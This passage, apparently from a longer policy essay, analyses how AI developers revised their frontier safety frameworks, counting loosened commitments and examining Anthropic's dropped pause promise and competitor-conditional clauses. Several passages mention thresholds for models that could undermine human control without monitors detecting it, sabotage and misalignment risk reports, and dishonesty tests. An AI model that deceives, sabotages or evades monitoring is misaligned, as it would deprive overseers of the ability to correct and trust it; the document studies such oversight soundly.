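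Some of OpenAI's loosenings are broad. In its beta framework, the company said it would run evaluations "continually", as often as needed to catch any non-trivial change in a model's capabilities. The second version applies to new or updated deployments that could plausibly reach a threshold not already addressed. According to a footnote, models that OpenAI distills or fine-tunes from one below the High threshold will not ordinarily need extra safety measures. OpenAI also removed persuasion from the framework and said it would handle that risk through other policies.

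At the other end, DeepMind's version 3.1 is the only revision with a fair number of changes and a clear majority of tightenings. Its loosenings are also open to argument. Zhu coded one threshold as removed, which covered models that could undermine human control without monitors being able to detect it or rule it out. Google wrote in its changelog that it had merged that area of risk into its thresholds for AI research. A coder who accepted the new thresholds as a replacement for the old one might have coded the change differently.

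The two extreme figures for xAI mean very little, since the 100% is one change out of one and the 25% is one out of four. Combining the company's four revisions gives 48 loosenings out of 68, or 71%, close to the overall figure.

Developers often loosened their frameworks by removing a number from a threshold or timetable. In its December 2025 framework, xAI would accept the risk of deploying a model only if the model was dishonest less than half the time on MASK, a test of whether models lie. Six months later, xAI had replaced this with a general statement that it applies risk acceptance criteria with a margin of security. Naver's new framework omits its earlier aim of evaluating its systems every quarter, or sooner if performance had increased sixfold. Microsoft had promised to repeat its deeper capability assessments at least every six months, but now promises to do so when a deployed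 model's risk profile changes materially, for example because users can fine-tune it.

Some of these changes are worse than others. A model that lies 49% of the time would have met xAI's old threshold, so removing the number may have reduced protection only slightly, but outsiders lost a way to check whether xAI had kept its word. Microsoft's new rule might even lead to more assessments if its models change often. However, it is harder to verify than a six-month schedule, because someone at Microsoft has to decide that a change is material.

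A few of the loosenings have no obvious connection with safety. Meta's first framework said the company intended to keep releasing its models openly, and the second doesn't. Zhu codes this as a removed commitment, which is correct under the rules because Meta is now bound to less. Many people who worry about catastrophic risk would be glad to see that commitment go, because a developer can't take back a model's weights after releasing them. A loosening in Zhu's sense frees the developer from something, which usually but not always leaves the public with less protection.

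The count also covers many kinds of promise. In the first version, Zhu found 473 material changes, including additions. The largest group, 84, concerned governance, and 68 concerned triggers and thresholds. Only 59 concerned what a developer must do about a test result, and 21 concerned outside evaluators. Changes to the few promises that people argue about most could therefore have little effect on the overall share.

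### Whether a few revisions drive the result

Anthropic's two rewrites and OpenAI's one account for 128 of the 229 loosenings in the table. Dropping all three leaves 101 loosenings out of 154, or 66%. Zhu also dropped each developer in turn and found that the share of loosenings ranged from 70% without Anthropic to 79% without either DeepMind or Meta. If each of the seven developers counts equally, however many promises it wrote, the average is 72%.

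Leaving out mixed changes or relocations still leaves the overall share at 70% or more, and none of these checks brings it close to half.

California's law took effect on 1 January 2026, and developers who must publicly justify a material change might be expected to weaken fewer promises. Whether the law seems to have made a difference depends heavily on Anthropic's version 3.0. In the first version's counts, the loosening share was 78% for the six revisions before that date and 76% for the six after it. Without either of Anthropic's rewrites, the share falls from 78% (66 of 85) to 64% (64 of 100).

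That fall comes almost entirely from Meta's revision and DeepMind's version 3.1, which both appeared in April 2026. The law may have influenced these revisions, or the two companies may have had more to tighten. Two revisions are too few to tell which explanation is right, but they make it risky to say that the direction of revision has been constant.

Zhu gives a 95% interval of 70% to 80% for the overall share. No sampling was involved, since the collection was meant to contain every public version. The interval instead describes the process behind the revisions, roughly how far the share might have differed if the developers had behaved in the same general way but made different particular edits. A simple formula gives nearly the same interval as the one Zhu uses. The standard error is

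√(0.75 × 0.25 ÷ 306) ≈ 0.025

and going about two standard errors either way gives 70% to 80%.

This interval treats the 306 changes as independent, but one decision can produce several changes. When Anthropic decided to stop making certain promises that applied regardless of what its competitors did, it loosened several commitments at once. Changes within a revision therefore tend to go the same way, and there are only twelve revisions. Applying a standard correction for clustering to the counts in the table roughly doubles the interval's width, giving a range of about 65% to 88%. Even this range is approximate because there are so few revisions, and the correction ignores that several came from the same company. The finding that most changes loosen commitments still looks secure, but the exact figure of 75% is uncertain.

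### What developers' own accounts leave out

Most people will read the announcement or changelog and never compare two versions of a framework, so it matters whether those sources give a fair impression of the direction of the changes. For each material change, Zhu asked whether someone who read only the developer's account would learn that the commitment had changed and in which direction. Eight of the twelve revisions have such an account, all except xAI's four.

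In the current version of the study, developers left out 70% of loosenings and 52% of tightenings, so readers would not have learned of them.

A reader who counted only the changes that the developers fully identified would underestimate the share of loosenings, but would still conclude that there was more loosening than tightening. In the first version's counts, the eight revisions contain 181 loosenings and 50 tightenings, so 78% of the changes are loosenings. The developers' accounts fully identify 46 of those loosenings and 25 of the tightenings, which would give a share of 65%.

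Google's September 2025 revision shows how the impression can be wrong. Google titled its announcement "Strengthening our Frontier Safety Framework" and said that it had "sharpened" the definitions of its capability levels. One of those definitions was the AI research threshold, from which Google had removed the "2x" figure. In Zhu's first set of codes, the announcement fully identified two of the revision's five tightenings and none of its sixteen loosenings.

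Across the eight revisions, the length of a developer's account of its changes had almost no relationship with how much it left out. Anthropic's account of version 3.0 was by far the longest, at 14,274 words, and explained in detail why the company was giving up its unilateral promise to pause, but in it Anthropic identified only nine of 57 loosenings. Accounts with more separate items tended to omit less, although eight revisions are too few to establish this.

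The difference between 70% and 52% is less reliable than the loosening share itself because it depends on what counts as identifying a change. Under Zhu's main definition, a developer that mentions the subject of a change without saying which way it went has not identified it. Zhu also tried a more lenient definition, under which a change goes unidentified only if the developer doesn't mention even its general subject, and the gap between loosenings and tightenings disappeared.

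Developers mention the subject of a loosened promise about as often as that of a tightened one, but they are less likely to say which way the loosened promise changed. For example, Microsoft's changelog describes the end of its six-month minimum as "adjusting the cadence" of its assessments to match emerging industry standards. Readers learn that the schedule changed but could easily assume that the assessments became more frequent.

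The finding therefore depends on the distinction between full and partial announcements, where the coders agreed least. It has also changed more than the loosening share did. The figures were 75% and 50% in the first version of the preprint, and the gap shrank from 25 percentage points to 18 when Zhu re-examined the disputed rows.

Loosenings were less visible than tightenings in seven of the eight revisions. Zhu initially put a good deal of weight on this, but the pattern is less consistent than it sounds. OpenAI's revision had only two tightenings, and Anthropic's version 3.0 and Naver's revision had three each. At Microsoft, the gap was seven of nine loosenings against three of four tightenings, which coding one change differently could reverse. The gap is clearest in DeepMind's version 3.1, whose changelog fully identified none of seven loosenings and six of nine tightenings, and in Meta's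 revision, where the figures were three of eleven and eight of twelve. In Anthropic's version 2.0, tightenings were less visible.

Zhu considers two explanations from the study of organisations for the gaps in changelogs. Diane Vaughan argued in her work on the Challenger disaster that people in specialised jobs may each see only part of what their organisation is doing, so no one sees how small departures add up. That would explain why changelogs are incomplete, but not why they are less complete for loosenings than for tightenings. The other explanation is that organisations show outsiders a formal structure that differs from what they do. If so, we would expect them to say more about changes that make them look good. Zhu thinks the evidence fits this explanation better, but doesn't claim that anyone meant to mislead. The people who write changelogs may simply be keen on the new measures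 they helped design.

Another possible explanation is that a company announcing a new document mostly describes what is in it, and so tends to leave out the promises it deleted. The first version's figures partly support this, since readers would have missed 35 of 42 removals (83%), compared with 96 of 135 weakenings (71%). But this can't fully explain the pattern, because readers would still have missed a larger share of weakenings than of tightenings (50%). They would also have missed 64% of additions, so developers did not reliably advertise their new promises either.

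Stelling and colleagues argue that changelogs would help outsiders tell whether a developer had learned something or weakened its commitments. Zhu's results suggest that this depends on what the changelog has to include. California requires a justification for a material modification, but a company can justify a revision thoughtfully while leaving out most of the changes. Zhu would instead require developers to list every material change and its direction. This would make changes much easier to count, but developers would be classifying their own revisions and would have an obvious interest in calling them tightenings.

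### What the count misses

The seven untraced pairs are DeepMind's first revision and six of Anthropic's. Zhu later traced one of these, Anthropic's revision from version 3.0 to 3.1, but left it out of the main count. Four of its five material changes were loosenings and the other was an addition. Including it would leave the overall share at 75%.

The other untraced revisions could change the figure somewhat but are very unlikely to move it across the 50% mark. Tightenings would equal loosenings only if those revisions contained 154 more tightenings than loosenings, and no revision that Zhu traced had more than about a dozen tightenings.

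A small revision can still matter a lot. The changelog for Anthropic's separate Frontier Compliance Framework shows that the company revised its threshold for automated AI research in July 2026 to match version 3.4 of the Responsible Scaling Policy. That threshold determines when some of Anthropic's most important promises apply. Zhu's count doesn't cover whether version 3.4 made the threshold easier or harder to cross, which matters more than whether one more row would change the total.

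The nineteen labelled pairs also omit changes that developers made without issuing a new version. Most of the nine replaced files differ only in trivial ways, such as a corrected spelling or an added link. In March 2025, however, Meta deleted the words "match or" from its statement of which models its framework covered, so the framework no longer covered a model that only equalled the best existing ones. Meta kept the same version number and published no account of the change. The deletion might exclude many models from a company that is trying to catch up with its competitors.

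Comparing versions of one document also doesn't show what happens when a developer starts another alongside it. The Midas Project, a nonprofit that monitors AI companies' policies, has criticised Anthropic for doing this. Gallagher writes in *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments* that Anthropic published its compliance framework just before California's law took effect, rather than submitting the Responsible Scaling Policy for legal compliance. She regards the compliance framework as much thinner because it defines levels of risk without attaching binding safeguards to them. On her account, Anthropic is legally bound only by this vague document and not by the detailed promises in the Responsible Scaling Policy. If she is right, writing a second document mattered for how firmly Anthropic was bound, though it changed no sentence of the first. Zhu's count would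 reflect that decision only where a promise later moved between the two.

The result comes from one preprint by one author. No one appears to have replicated it, published a rival count or replied on behalf of a developer, which is unsurprising for a study only a few months old. Others could easily start checking it, because Zhu has released the texts, codes and scripts and promises to record corrections in a public file. The preprint's revision was itself a modest test, since recoding the disputed rows moved the main figure by only two points.

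The closest thing to a second opinion comes from Stelling and colleagues, who listed changes in the frameworks of xAI and DeepMind, the two companies that revised theirs during the assessment. They concluded that some commitments had become weaker or less specific without clear justification. Zhu reached a similar conclusion for both companies, but the two studies are not independent. Several of the worked examples that guided Zhu's coding came from their lists, and in at least one disputed case Zhu cited their reading when changing a code from "strengthened" to "weakened".

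Stelling and colleagues sometimes read the text differently from Zhu. xAI had promised to have outsiders attack its safeguards. Stelling and colleagues match that promise to a sentence in the later version that says only that xAI "may" give outside testers unredacted copies of its publications. Zhu treats that sentence as a separate promise about disclosure and matches the testing promise to a different passage. Both conclude that the testing promise got weaker, but they disagree about which passage shows it, and comparing only their totals would hide that disagreement.

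The Midas Project's monitor, Watchtower, has looked for unannounced edits to the policies of sixteen companies since 2024, according to Zhu. It can catch changes that a study of labelled versions would miss, and it covers more companies. But it doesn't trace every commitment in a document, so it gives no count of tightenings to compare with the loosenings. It records violations of policies as well as changes to them. Gallagher puts only Anthropic's case under the heading of changing the rules. She accuses OpenAI, Google and xAI of evading or ignoring the rules they already had.

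## Promises to pause or withhold a model, and how they were rewritten

Zhu's count gives a promise to stop training a dangerous model the same weight as a promise to publish a summary. The few promises that say what a developer must do about a dangerous test result need a closer reading. Critics say that developers promised in early frameworks to stop in certain circumstances, but in later ones promise only to assess, report and decide. Whether the critics are right depends on what triggers each promise, what the developer must then do, and how it can avoid doing it.

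### Anthropic's promise from 2023 to 2025

In version 1.0 of its policy, Anthropic committed to "pause the scaling and/or delay the deployment of new models" whenever its ability to build them exceeded its ability to follow its safety rules. "Scaling" covered any broad increase in capabilities, whether from more computing power or better algorithms. In *Responsible Capability Scaling*, a statement welcoming the British government's support for such policies, the company called this commitment perhaps the "most notable aspect" of its policy, which it said it was adopting unilaterally.

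Anthropic grouped the rules into AI Safety Levels, modelled loosely on the biosafety levels for handling dangerous pathogens. Level 2 covered the models of 2023. A model reached level 3 if it would substantially increase the risk of catastrophic misuse or showed early signs of being able to copy itself and survive without human help. Before training such a model, Anthropic needed security strong enough that non-state attackers were unlikely to steal its weights. The company could release the model only if world-class experts attacked its safeguards and failed to extract seriously dangerous help.

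Anthropic wanted its tests to give early warning. It measured progress in *effective compute*, roughly the computing power a model would have taken to train without any improvement in technique. It aimed to set the tests to trigger at one-sixth of the level that worried it, and to repeat them every time effective compute quadrupled. A model that fell just short of triggering them could therefore reach at most 4 ÷ 6, or two-thirds, of that level before the next test.

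If a model triggered a test for the next level before that level's safeguards were ready, Anthropic had to pause training and check whether the result was a false positive. If the model was nowhere near the next level, training could resume, but only after Anthropic had built better tests and updated the policy. If the model was close, training had to wait for the safeguards. If it had already passed the level, Anthropic would immediately lock down the weights, and senior staff would decide whether to delete them. The company also promised to manage its finances so that it could afford a pause.

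Version 2.0 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2024) replaced this procedure with a more flexible one. If a model needed level 3 safeguards that weren't ready, Anthropic would "act promptly to reduce interim risk to acceptable levels". The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer could approve interim measures that gave the same assurance as those safeguards but were quicker or simpler to put in place, such as blocking some of the model's answers or keeping its weights on an isolated network. If several measures were safe enough, Anthropic would choose the one that changed its customers' experience least.

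The policy still backed "act promptly" with specific consequences, although the phrase alone sounds like the erosion that critics describe. If interim measures couldn't control the risk, Anthropic would withdraw a released model. If it couldn't secure the weights, it would delete them, a firmer commitment than in version 1.0, which had only required senior staff to consider deletion. Anthropic would also pause training on any new model at least as capable as one that already needed level 3 security, until that security was in place. The wording of this pause didn't mention interim substitutes.

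Version 2.0 also changed the burden of proof. Under version 1.0, the stricter rules applied only after a model triggered a predefined test. Version 2.0 required Anthropic to show that a model was far enough below a threshold, or else treat it as having crossed the threshold. The new rule is stricter when Anthropic is unsure what its models can do.

This revision did turn one hard trigger into a process. In version 1.0, a model met the self-copying threshold if it succeeded on half the attempts at a listed set of tasks, so this was probably the easiest threshold in the policy to check. Version 2.0 made it a "checkpoint" that would prompt further testing and faster preparation but wouldn't automatically require stronger safeguards. According to the changelog in version 3.0 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the company had chosen the original trigger partly to have some threshold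 in place while it learned more about the threat, and it no longer thought those abilities called for level 3 safeguards. Anthropic may well be right about that, but the change still fits the critics' description.

In March 2025, version 2.1 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) still described the policy as a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without adequate safeguards. But in that version Anthropic dropped its promise to define the tests for each level before it reached the level below. Under version 1.0, training had to wait if Anthropic hadn't defined those tests. Anthropic's reason for the change was that dangerous capabilities don't naturally come grouped into levels.

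### What version 3.0 left in place

In February 2026, Anthropic removed its general promise to pause, its specific promise to pause at the security threshold, and its promise to delete weights. It moved the most demanding safeguards into a list of industry-wide recommendations that it says it "cannot commit to following" on its own.

The remaining promises to delay are in an appendix about competitors. They apply only to "highly capable" models, which Anthropic defined at the time as those that could compress two years of AI progress, at the 2018–2024 rate, into one year.

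| What Anthropic knows about its competitors | What it promises |
|---|---|
| It has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have a highly capable model | To delay development and deployment until it can argue strongly that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead |
| It has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model, or about to have one, can argue strongly that catastrophic risk is contained | To delay until it matches or exceeds those competitors' overall reduction of risk, as far as it can tell |
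| It has strong evidence that a competitor has a significantly better safeguard, which Anthropic could adopt at similar or lower cost | To make a significant effort to match the safeguard, without necessarily delaying |

The table has no row for a close race in which at least one competitor is careless, because Anthropic makes no promise to delay in that case. Anthropic gives this case as its reason for the rewrite, and it is probably the one that worries outsiders most.

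The burden of proof has also shifted. Under version 2.0, if Anthropic couldn't tell whether a model was dangerous, it had to act as though it was. Under version 3.0, it must delay only if it has clear or strong evidence about its competitors. It acknowledges that it will often lack the information to know which scenario applies, and says it will then use its best judgement.

Even Anthropic's promise to delay when it is ahead has a time limit. If it were a year ahead of its rivals and needed eighteen months to make its model safe, it would have to wait while its lead shrank, but could then proceed with the safety work unfinished. Anthropic stated in November 2026 that it had met its threshold for automated research, so whether it owes such a delay now probably depends mostly on how it judges its lead. Version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) still has an appendix of commitments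 related to competitors.

Version 3.0 also includes a commitment about how well Anthropic protects its models, not just about process. Whatever its competitors do, Anthropic promises to keep its protections against chemical and biological misuse at least as strong as the level 3 safeguards it already had. Someone could in principle catch the company breaking this promise. But as GovAI points out, it is unclear whether Anthropic would pause if it couldn't meet its remaining commitments. The text doesn't say what happens if Anthropic falls below the standard.

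### How binding the old promise was

The claim that version 3.0 broke a promise requires evidence that the earlier promise was firm. The 2023 commitment was clear about the action, since "pause training" leaves little room for interpretation, but much less clear about the trigger. Apart from the self-copying tasks, the trigger depended on whether a model would "substantially increase" the risk of catastrophe compared with search engines and textbooks, and Anthropic had to judge this itself.

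Anthropic later found it harder than it had expected to judge a model's risk. Its February 2026 announcement describes a "zone of ambiguity" in biology. The company's models now pass most of the quick tests, so it can no longer argue strongly that the risk is low, but passing those tests doesn't show that the risk is high either. Anthropic supported a long laboratory trial to find out more, but the results were ambiguous, and more powerful models are available by the time such studies finish.

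In version 1.0, Anthropic also said it could imagine loosening its restrictions substantially in an "extreme emergency", such as a rogue state scaling so recklessly that global catastrophe was imminent. It would do so only in consultation with governments and would explain its reasons publicly as far as possible. But it would not rate a model as less dangerous because other companies' language models already offered similar help, since doing so could start a "race to the bottom".

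The second version of Anthropic's policy gave the company a much broader way out of its commitments. GovAI quotes a footnote saying that Anthropic might lower its safeguards if another developer passed one of the policy's thresholds, or was about to, without equivalent protections. If Anthropic lowered them, it would also invest significantly in persuading the US government to regulate the danger. Because of this clause, GovAI concludes that all of Anthropic's commitments were already conditional in principle well before version 3.0.

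The earlier promise still constrained Anthropic despite its exit clause, because using the exit required Anthropic to conclude that a particular competitor was crossing a particular line without equivalent safeguards. Under version 3.0, Anthropic can go ahead even if no competitor has done so. Some accountability remains. If Anthropic relies heavily on the argument that its own models add little to the danger posed by other developers' models, its board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate oversight body, must both approve the report explaining the decision. Anthropic must also publish what it knows about its competitors and what it has done to encourage regulation.

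According to GovAI, Holden Karnofsky, who led the work on version 3.0, calls the move away from "implied unilateral commitments" its biggest change. "Implied" is too weak for version 1.0, in which Anthropic says directly that it commits to pause training before a model's capabilities outstrip its security. Only the more general promise in that version is drawn from the wider scheme ("thus implies that we commit to pause"). Karnofsky's description fits version 2.0 better because of its footnote.

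The board could also amend the policy after consulting the Trust, as it eventually did, and this was the most important way out of the promise. Anthropic said openly from the start that the document would change, though it expected most updates to be incremental. A reader in 2023 could reasonably have expected new tests and new safety levels, but not the removal of the promise that Anthropic had singled out as most notable.

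The old policy came closest to forcing a pause in May 2025. Anthropic could no longer rule out that some of its models had reached level 3, so it activated the level 3 safeguards as a precaution, which is how the burden of proof in version 2.0 was meant to work. Because the safeguards were ready, Anthropic did not need to pause. No version of the promise appears to have forced a pause before the company withdrew it.

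Anthropic had also made the standard easier to meet that month. Version 2.2 excluded sophisticated insiders from the attackers that level 3 security had to stop, whereas earlier versions had excluded only insiders working for a state. Anthropic reasoned that the biological threat came from large numbers of people using an unguarded model, and that a jailbreak was more likely than a theft to lead to this. The argument is plausible, but the old policy's clearest success still came with a late change to the requirements.

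### Anthropic's case for the rewrite

Anthropic credits the old policy with leading it to build filters against chemical and biological misuse, and says the level 3 safeguards proved feasible at a reasonable cost. But it argues that this approach wouldn't work at the next levels.

The central argument against a unilateral pause is the collective action problem. If one careful company pauses, careless ones will set the pace. Semafor reports that an executive told TIME that unilateral commitments didn't make sense "if competitors are blazing ahead".

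How strong this argument is depends on the kind of danger. Imagine five developers, each with an independent 1% chance of causing a catastrophe in a given year through an accident with its own models. The combined risk is

1 − 0.99⁵ ≈ 4.9%

If five developers each pose an independent 1% risk, the total risk is 1 − 0.99⁵ ≈ 4.9%. If one of them stops, it falls to 1 − 0.99⁴ ≈ 3.9%. The pause would be pointless only if it raised the risk from each of the other four to about 1.25%. Anthropic therefore needs to show that its presence makes its rivals safer by roughly that much, through its research or its example. That could be true, but it is a much stronger claim than that one company can't remove the whole risk.

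A terrorist who can't use one company's model can try another's, so if several models would help equally, a pause by one developer might save almost no one. This argument against pausing alone is much stronger for a promise about bioweapons than for one about a developer losing control of its own systems, yet Anthropic applied it to both.

Anthropic also argues that it couldn't, on its own, have met the requirements for the most advanced models. Its example is SL5, the highest of RAND's security levels, which is meant to stop top-priority operations by the most capable state hackers. RAND called SL5 "currently not possible" and thought it would probably require help from the national security community. A company that promises to pause until it reaches SL5 is therefore committing to an indefinite pause.

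But the example, SL5, is harder to meet than the requirement Anthropic was about to face. GovAI equates the next security standard in the old policy with SL4, one level lower, and Anthropic now recommends roughly SL4 to the whole industry for models that can automate research. SL4 might still have taken one company years to reach, but RAND's assessment of SL5 doesn't show that. It also doesn't contradict Anthropic's 2024 statement that its required safeguards were achievable with enough investment and planning, because that statement was mainly about the policy's level 3 safeguards, which Anthropic did achieve.

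The old promise could also distort Anthropic's judgement about its own models. As GovAI explains, reaching a higher threshold would have forced the company to adopt very expensive safeguards or to pause, so it had an incentive not to declare that a model had reached one. This is a good argument, and it applies to any rule that penalizes a company for its own bad test results. But Anthropic could have addressed the problem without removing the penalty, by letting an outside body decide when a model had reached a threshold.

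Anthropic links these problems to politics. It had hoped that reaching a threshold would give it evidence to persuade governments and other companies to act. But the evidence was ambiguous and American policy had shifted towards competitiveness and growth, so a pause might have hurt Anthropic a great deal and persuaded nobody. The company says it could have technically kept its promise by defining the higher levels, which it had left undefined, in ways that were easy to meet, but that this would have undermined the spirit of the policy. It deserves some credit for not doing so, because outsiders would have found a quiet redefinition much harder to notice.

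### The case against it

People want a promise to pause for situations in which pausing would be hard for the company. If a company will keep the promise only while doing so is easy, outsiders learn almost nothing from it about what the company will do when it matters. In 2023, Anthropic described its level 3 commitments as "difficult, binding constraints" that might become relevant within a year or two. It withdrew the promise to pause in 2026, when, by its own account, it had not yet reached the levels at which it might have had to pause.

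This criticism is right about the pause but too sweeping about the policy as a whole. Anthropic did build the level 3 safeguards, and it says the threat of delay helped get them built. The old promise seems to have worked as a deadline for safeguards the company could put in place, but it gave much less assurance that the company would stop if it couldn't.

GovAI's two analysts began with a negative view of version 3.0 and became more positive as they studied it. They still think that dropping the promise to pause makes Anthropic more likely to release models with unacceptable risks, because breaking a public promise would have damaged its reputation and perhaps led regulators to act. They also think a pause would have credibly warned everyone else, and that Anthropic would cause less alarm by reporting high risk and then justifying a release. They are less troubled than some other critics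 partly because they had never thought Anthropic was likely to pause.

Some people have also reportedly lost trust in Anthropic, which let them believe that its promise to pause was binding despite the escape clause. The company either abandoned a firm promise or let the public overestimate a conditional one for more than two years.

GovAI compares three options Anthropic had: keep the promise and pause when necessary, keep it and use the escape clause, or drop it and explain why. GovAI prefers the last, because using the escape clause would have encouraged Anthropic to argue that its models added little risk even when they added a lot.

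That incentive remains because version 3.0 also lets Anthropic justify a release by pointing to the risks from its competitors. The comparison also omits a compromise in which Anthropic could have kept the pause as the default and let the board lift it through a published decision naming the competitor and the missing safeguard. That would have answered the argument about careless rivals without requiring Anthropic to stop forever. Anthropic would still have judged its own thresholds, but the new policy has the same problem.

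GovAI also worries that the many companies that modelled their frameworks on Anthropic's may use its rewrite as an excuse to weaken their own promises without adding anything in return. It further argues that if Anthropic believes only collective action can solve the problem, it should be pressing harder for regulation than it has been.

The criticism that Anthropic replaced a hard commitment with process language is largely correct, but only from February 2026. Version 2.0 softened the first response to a dangerous result, but it kept the pause and made the deletion of weights more certain. Version 3.0 removed both the pause and the deletion of weights. Anthropic has since voluntarily paused the general release of new advanced models, but an outsider reading the policy could not have relied on Anthropic to do so.

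### OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI

OpenAI's beta framework allowed the company to release a model only if its risk after mitigation was medium or lower, and to continue developing one only if that risk was high or lower. Both limits depended on how much OpenAI judged its own safeguards to reduce risk. OpenAI could release a model with dangerous abilities if it decided that the safeguards had brought the model's score down to medium.

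Version 2 states more openly that OpenAI judges whether the safeguards required at the High and Critical levels are sufficient. OpenAI also says it will halt further development at the Critical level until it has specified adequate safeguards. The remaining halt is a real consequence commitment, but OpenAI can end it by writing a standard and judging that its safeguards meet it. The thesis holds only partly here, because the beta also left the decisive judgement to the company.

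The larger change in version 2 was a clause that lets OpenAI adjust its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI would first have to confirm that the risks had changed, acknowledge the adjustment publicly, and judge that it didn't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. OpenAI also says it would keep its safeguards more protective than the other developer's. The clause is narrower than Anthropic's 2024 footnote in one way, because it requires a competitor to have released a system, not just to be on track to cross a threshold.

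Google DeepMind fits the thesis poorly because its commitments were weaker to begin with. Its security levels were already only recommendations. Its main barrier to release, a governance body's approval of the safety case, was always a commitment to follow an internal process, and version 3.0 kept it. Version 3.0 did make the process less demanding in places and added risk relative to competitors as a consideration, but it didn't replace a clear promise to stop.

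Meta's change from "Do not release" to "Deploy with mitigations" is smaller in substance than it looks, although its wording is the most dramatic. Under the first framework, Meta was already supposed to reduce a high-risk model to moderate risk, after which the ban would no longer apply. Under both versions, Meta can release the model once it is satisfied with its safeguards.

The default did change, though, and that can affect decisions inside a company. People who want to launch a model labelled "Do not release" have to get it out of that category first, whereas launching is the expected result for a model labelled "Deploy with mitigations". The second framework's demand for strong additional evidence that the safeguards work may offset some of this, depending on how strictly Meta applies it. The revision can fairly be called a loosening, but the promise is still tied to a specified level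 of risk and requires more than considering the matter.

xAI had the most testable promise of the five companies, the limit on dishonesty in the MASK test that it has since dropped. Anyone with access to the model could have run that test, whereas outsiders can't easily check whether a safety case is adequate. For xAI, the thesis is right about precision.

Besides being lenient, the old limit was easy to game, because a developer can train a model to do well on a known benchmark without making it honest elsewhere. It also applied to deployment rather than development, so failing the test would not have required xAI to stop training. The limit was therefore not a strong promise to pause, though xAI did give up a checkable number.

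### When one company's promise depends on another's

Four of these five developers now have a rule that lets a competitor's behaviour change their own obligations. Anthropic's is the most elaborate. OpenAI may lower its requirements after another developer carelessly releases a model, and DeepMind may consider risk relative to competitors. Meta's rule is less obvious because it comes from the words "uniquely enable" in its thresholds.

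Each rule makes some sense alone, but together they could let one company's release weaken the requirements on the others. Suppose a sixth company releases a model that gives dangerous help with biology and has almost no safeguards. OpenAI could then consider lowering its requirements. DeepMind's next model would look less dangerous by comparison, and Meta's might no longer count as uniquely enabling anything. If that company also had a highly capable model, Anthropic could no longer say that all its competitors had strong safeguards, so it would lose one of its two reasons to delay. Zhu's method would record no change, because the text of the frameworks would be the same.

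Such rules can also make a policy stricter. If every competitor could show that its models were safe, Anthropic would have to match them or delay, which no earlier version of its policy required in those terms. Anthropic also promises to make a significant effort to copy a better safeguard if it could adopt it at similar cost. GovAI welcomes this as support for a race to the top and would like other companies to do the same. But the promise doesn't cover costlier safeguards, even if they work much better, and it doesn't commit Anthropic to holding back a model while it adopts a better safeguard.

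## What the revisions added: new risks, reports and outside review

People who believe in the ratchet usually have in mind additions such as new risks to test for, regular public reports and outside reviews, rather than the rules about competitors that developers have also added. The loosening share leaves out all 173 additions that Zhu found, some of which cover matters the first frameworks barely touched. An addition is worth more if an outsider could tell when the developer broke it, and if keeping it could stop the developer from doing something it wanted to do.

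### New risks and new roles

In September 2025, Google DeepMind added a threshold for harmful manipulation. A model crosses the threshold if it could systematically and substantially change people's beliefs and behavior in high-stakes situations, in ways reasonably expected to cause severe harm. OpenAI had dropped persuasion from its framework five months earlier, so the two companies moved in opposite directions on much the same risk. Google's threshold has no numbers, and an outsider would struggle to prove that a model had crossed it. A breach would be clear only if Google itself concluded that a model had crossed the threshold and then released it before a governance body had approved the safety case.

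Anthropic gave loss of control its own place in version 3.0, under the heading of misaligned AI systems in high-stakes settings. The old policy required a written case about misalignment only once a model had crossed a threshold for automated AI research. The new threshold applies earlier, as soon as it is plausible that a widely trusted AI system could carry out sabotage that makes a later global catastrophe much more likely. But the duty is softer, because Anthropic previously had to explain how it had mitigated the risks and now promises to describe its models' capabilities and tendencies, its monitoring and the level of risk in its Risk Reports. It expects to be able to argue strongly that its models won't commit such sabotage, but doesn't guarantee that it can. A report that described an alarming situation would still meet the commitment, as long as it covered these subjects.

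Other additions name the people responsible for managing risk. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on risks from AI, compared the frameworks in force in late 2025 with the EU Code of Practice, which asks companies to assign responsibility for overseeing and checking their risk management. Anthropic had a Responsible Scaling Officer and OpenAI had a Safety Advisory Group, but the institute couldn't identify Meta's "leadership team" or find any oversight body at xAI. A promise to appoint someone is easy to check and keep, but it matters more what that person can do if the chief executive disagrees.

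Version 3.2 of Anthropic's policy is a better example because it gave the Long-Term Benefit Trust the power to make Anthropic arrange an outside review of a Risk Report. The Trust must also approve the reviewers. The review can be private, however, so the public might never learn of a refusal.

### When a report or review constrains a release

Anthropic's Risk Reports are the most substantial addition in any of the revisions. In them, the company must assess the risk that remains from each kind of threat after its safeguards. It must also say when it thinks a model poses a significant risk in absolute terms, even if its rivals' models are just as dangerous.

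In October 2025, Bowman, Wagner and colleagues (2025), in *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report*, assessed the risk of sabotage by the company's deployed models "as practice" for possible future obligations, and published an internal review and one by METR alongside it. Four months later, Version 3.0 committed the company to doing something similar routinely. This is roughly how frameworks should improve if the ratchet claim is right.

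The reports have also contained bad news. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026) describes an eleven-month gap in safeguards that Anthropic disclosed in its August report. In the same report, Anthropic raised its estimate of the risk from misalignment from "very low" to "low" and revealed an internal model that it had no plans to release. In *Anthropic Risk Report* (2026), the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz says he was wrong to be sceptical of the reports at first, because Anthropic was disclosing a lot that it didn't have to. He adds that this assumes the company isn't leaving out the worst.

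Even with these additions, a report may not be able to stop a release. A process commitment constrains a decision if the step must happen before the decision and a bad result has consequences. Several of the best-known steps fail to meet one or both conditions.

| Step | Must it come before the release? | Can a bad result stop the release? |
|---|---|---|
| A Google DeepMind governance body reviews the safety case | Yes | Yes, if the body withholds approval |
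| OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group recommends whether safeguards are sufficient | Yes | Not by itself, because OpenAI's leadership can reject the advice, though a board committee can reverse the leadership |
| Anthropic publishes an analysis of a significantly more capable model | It comes with the public release | No |
| Anthropic publishes its regular Risk Report | No, it comes every three to six months | Only if those who approve the report decide to change their plans |
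| Outsiders review an Anthropic Risk Report | No | No |

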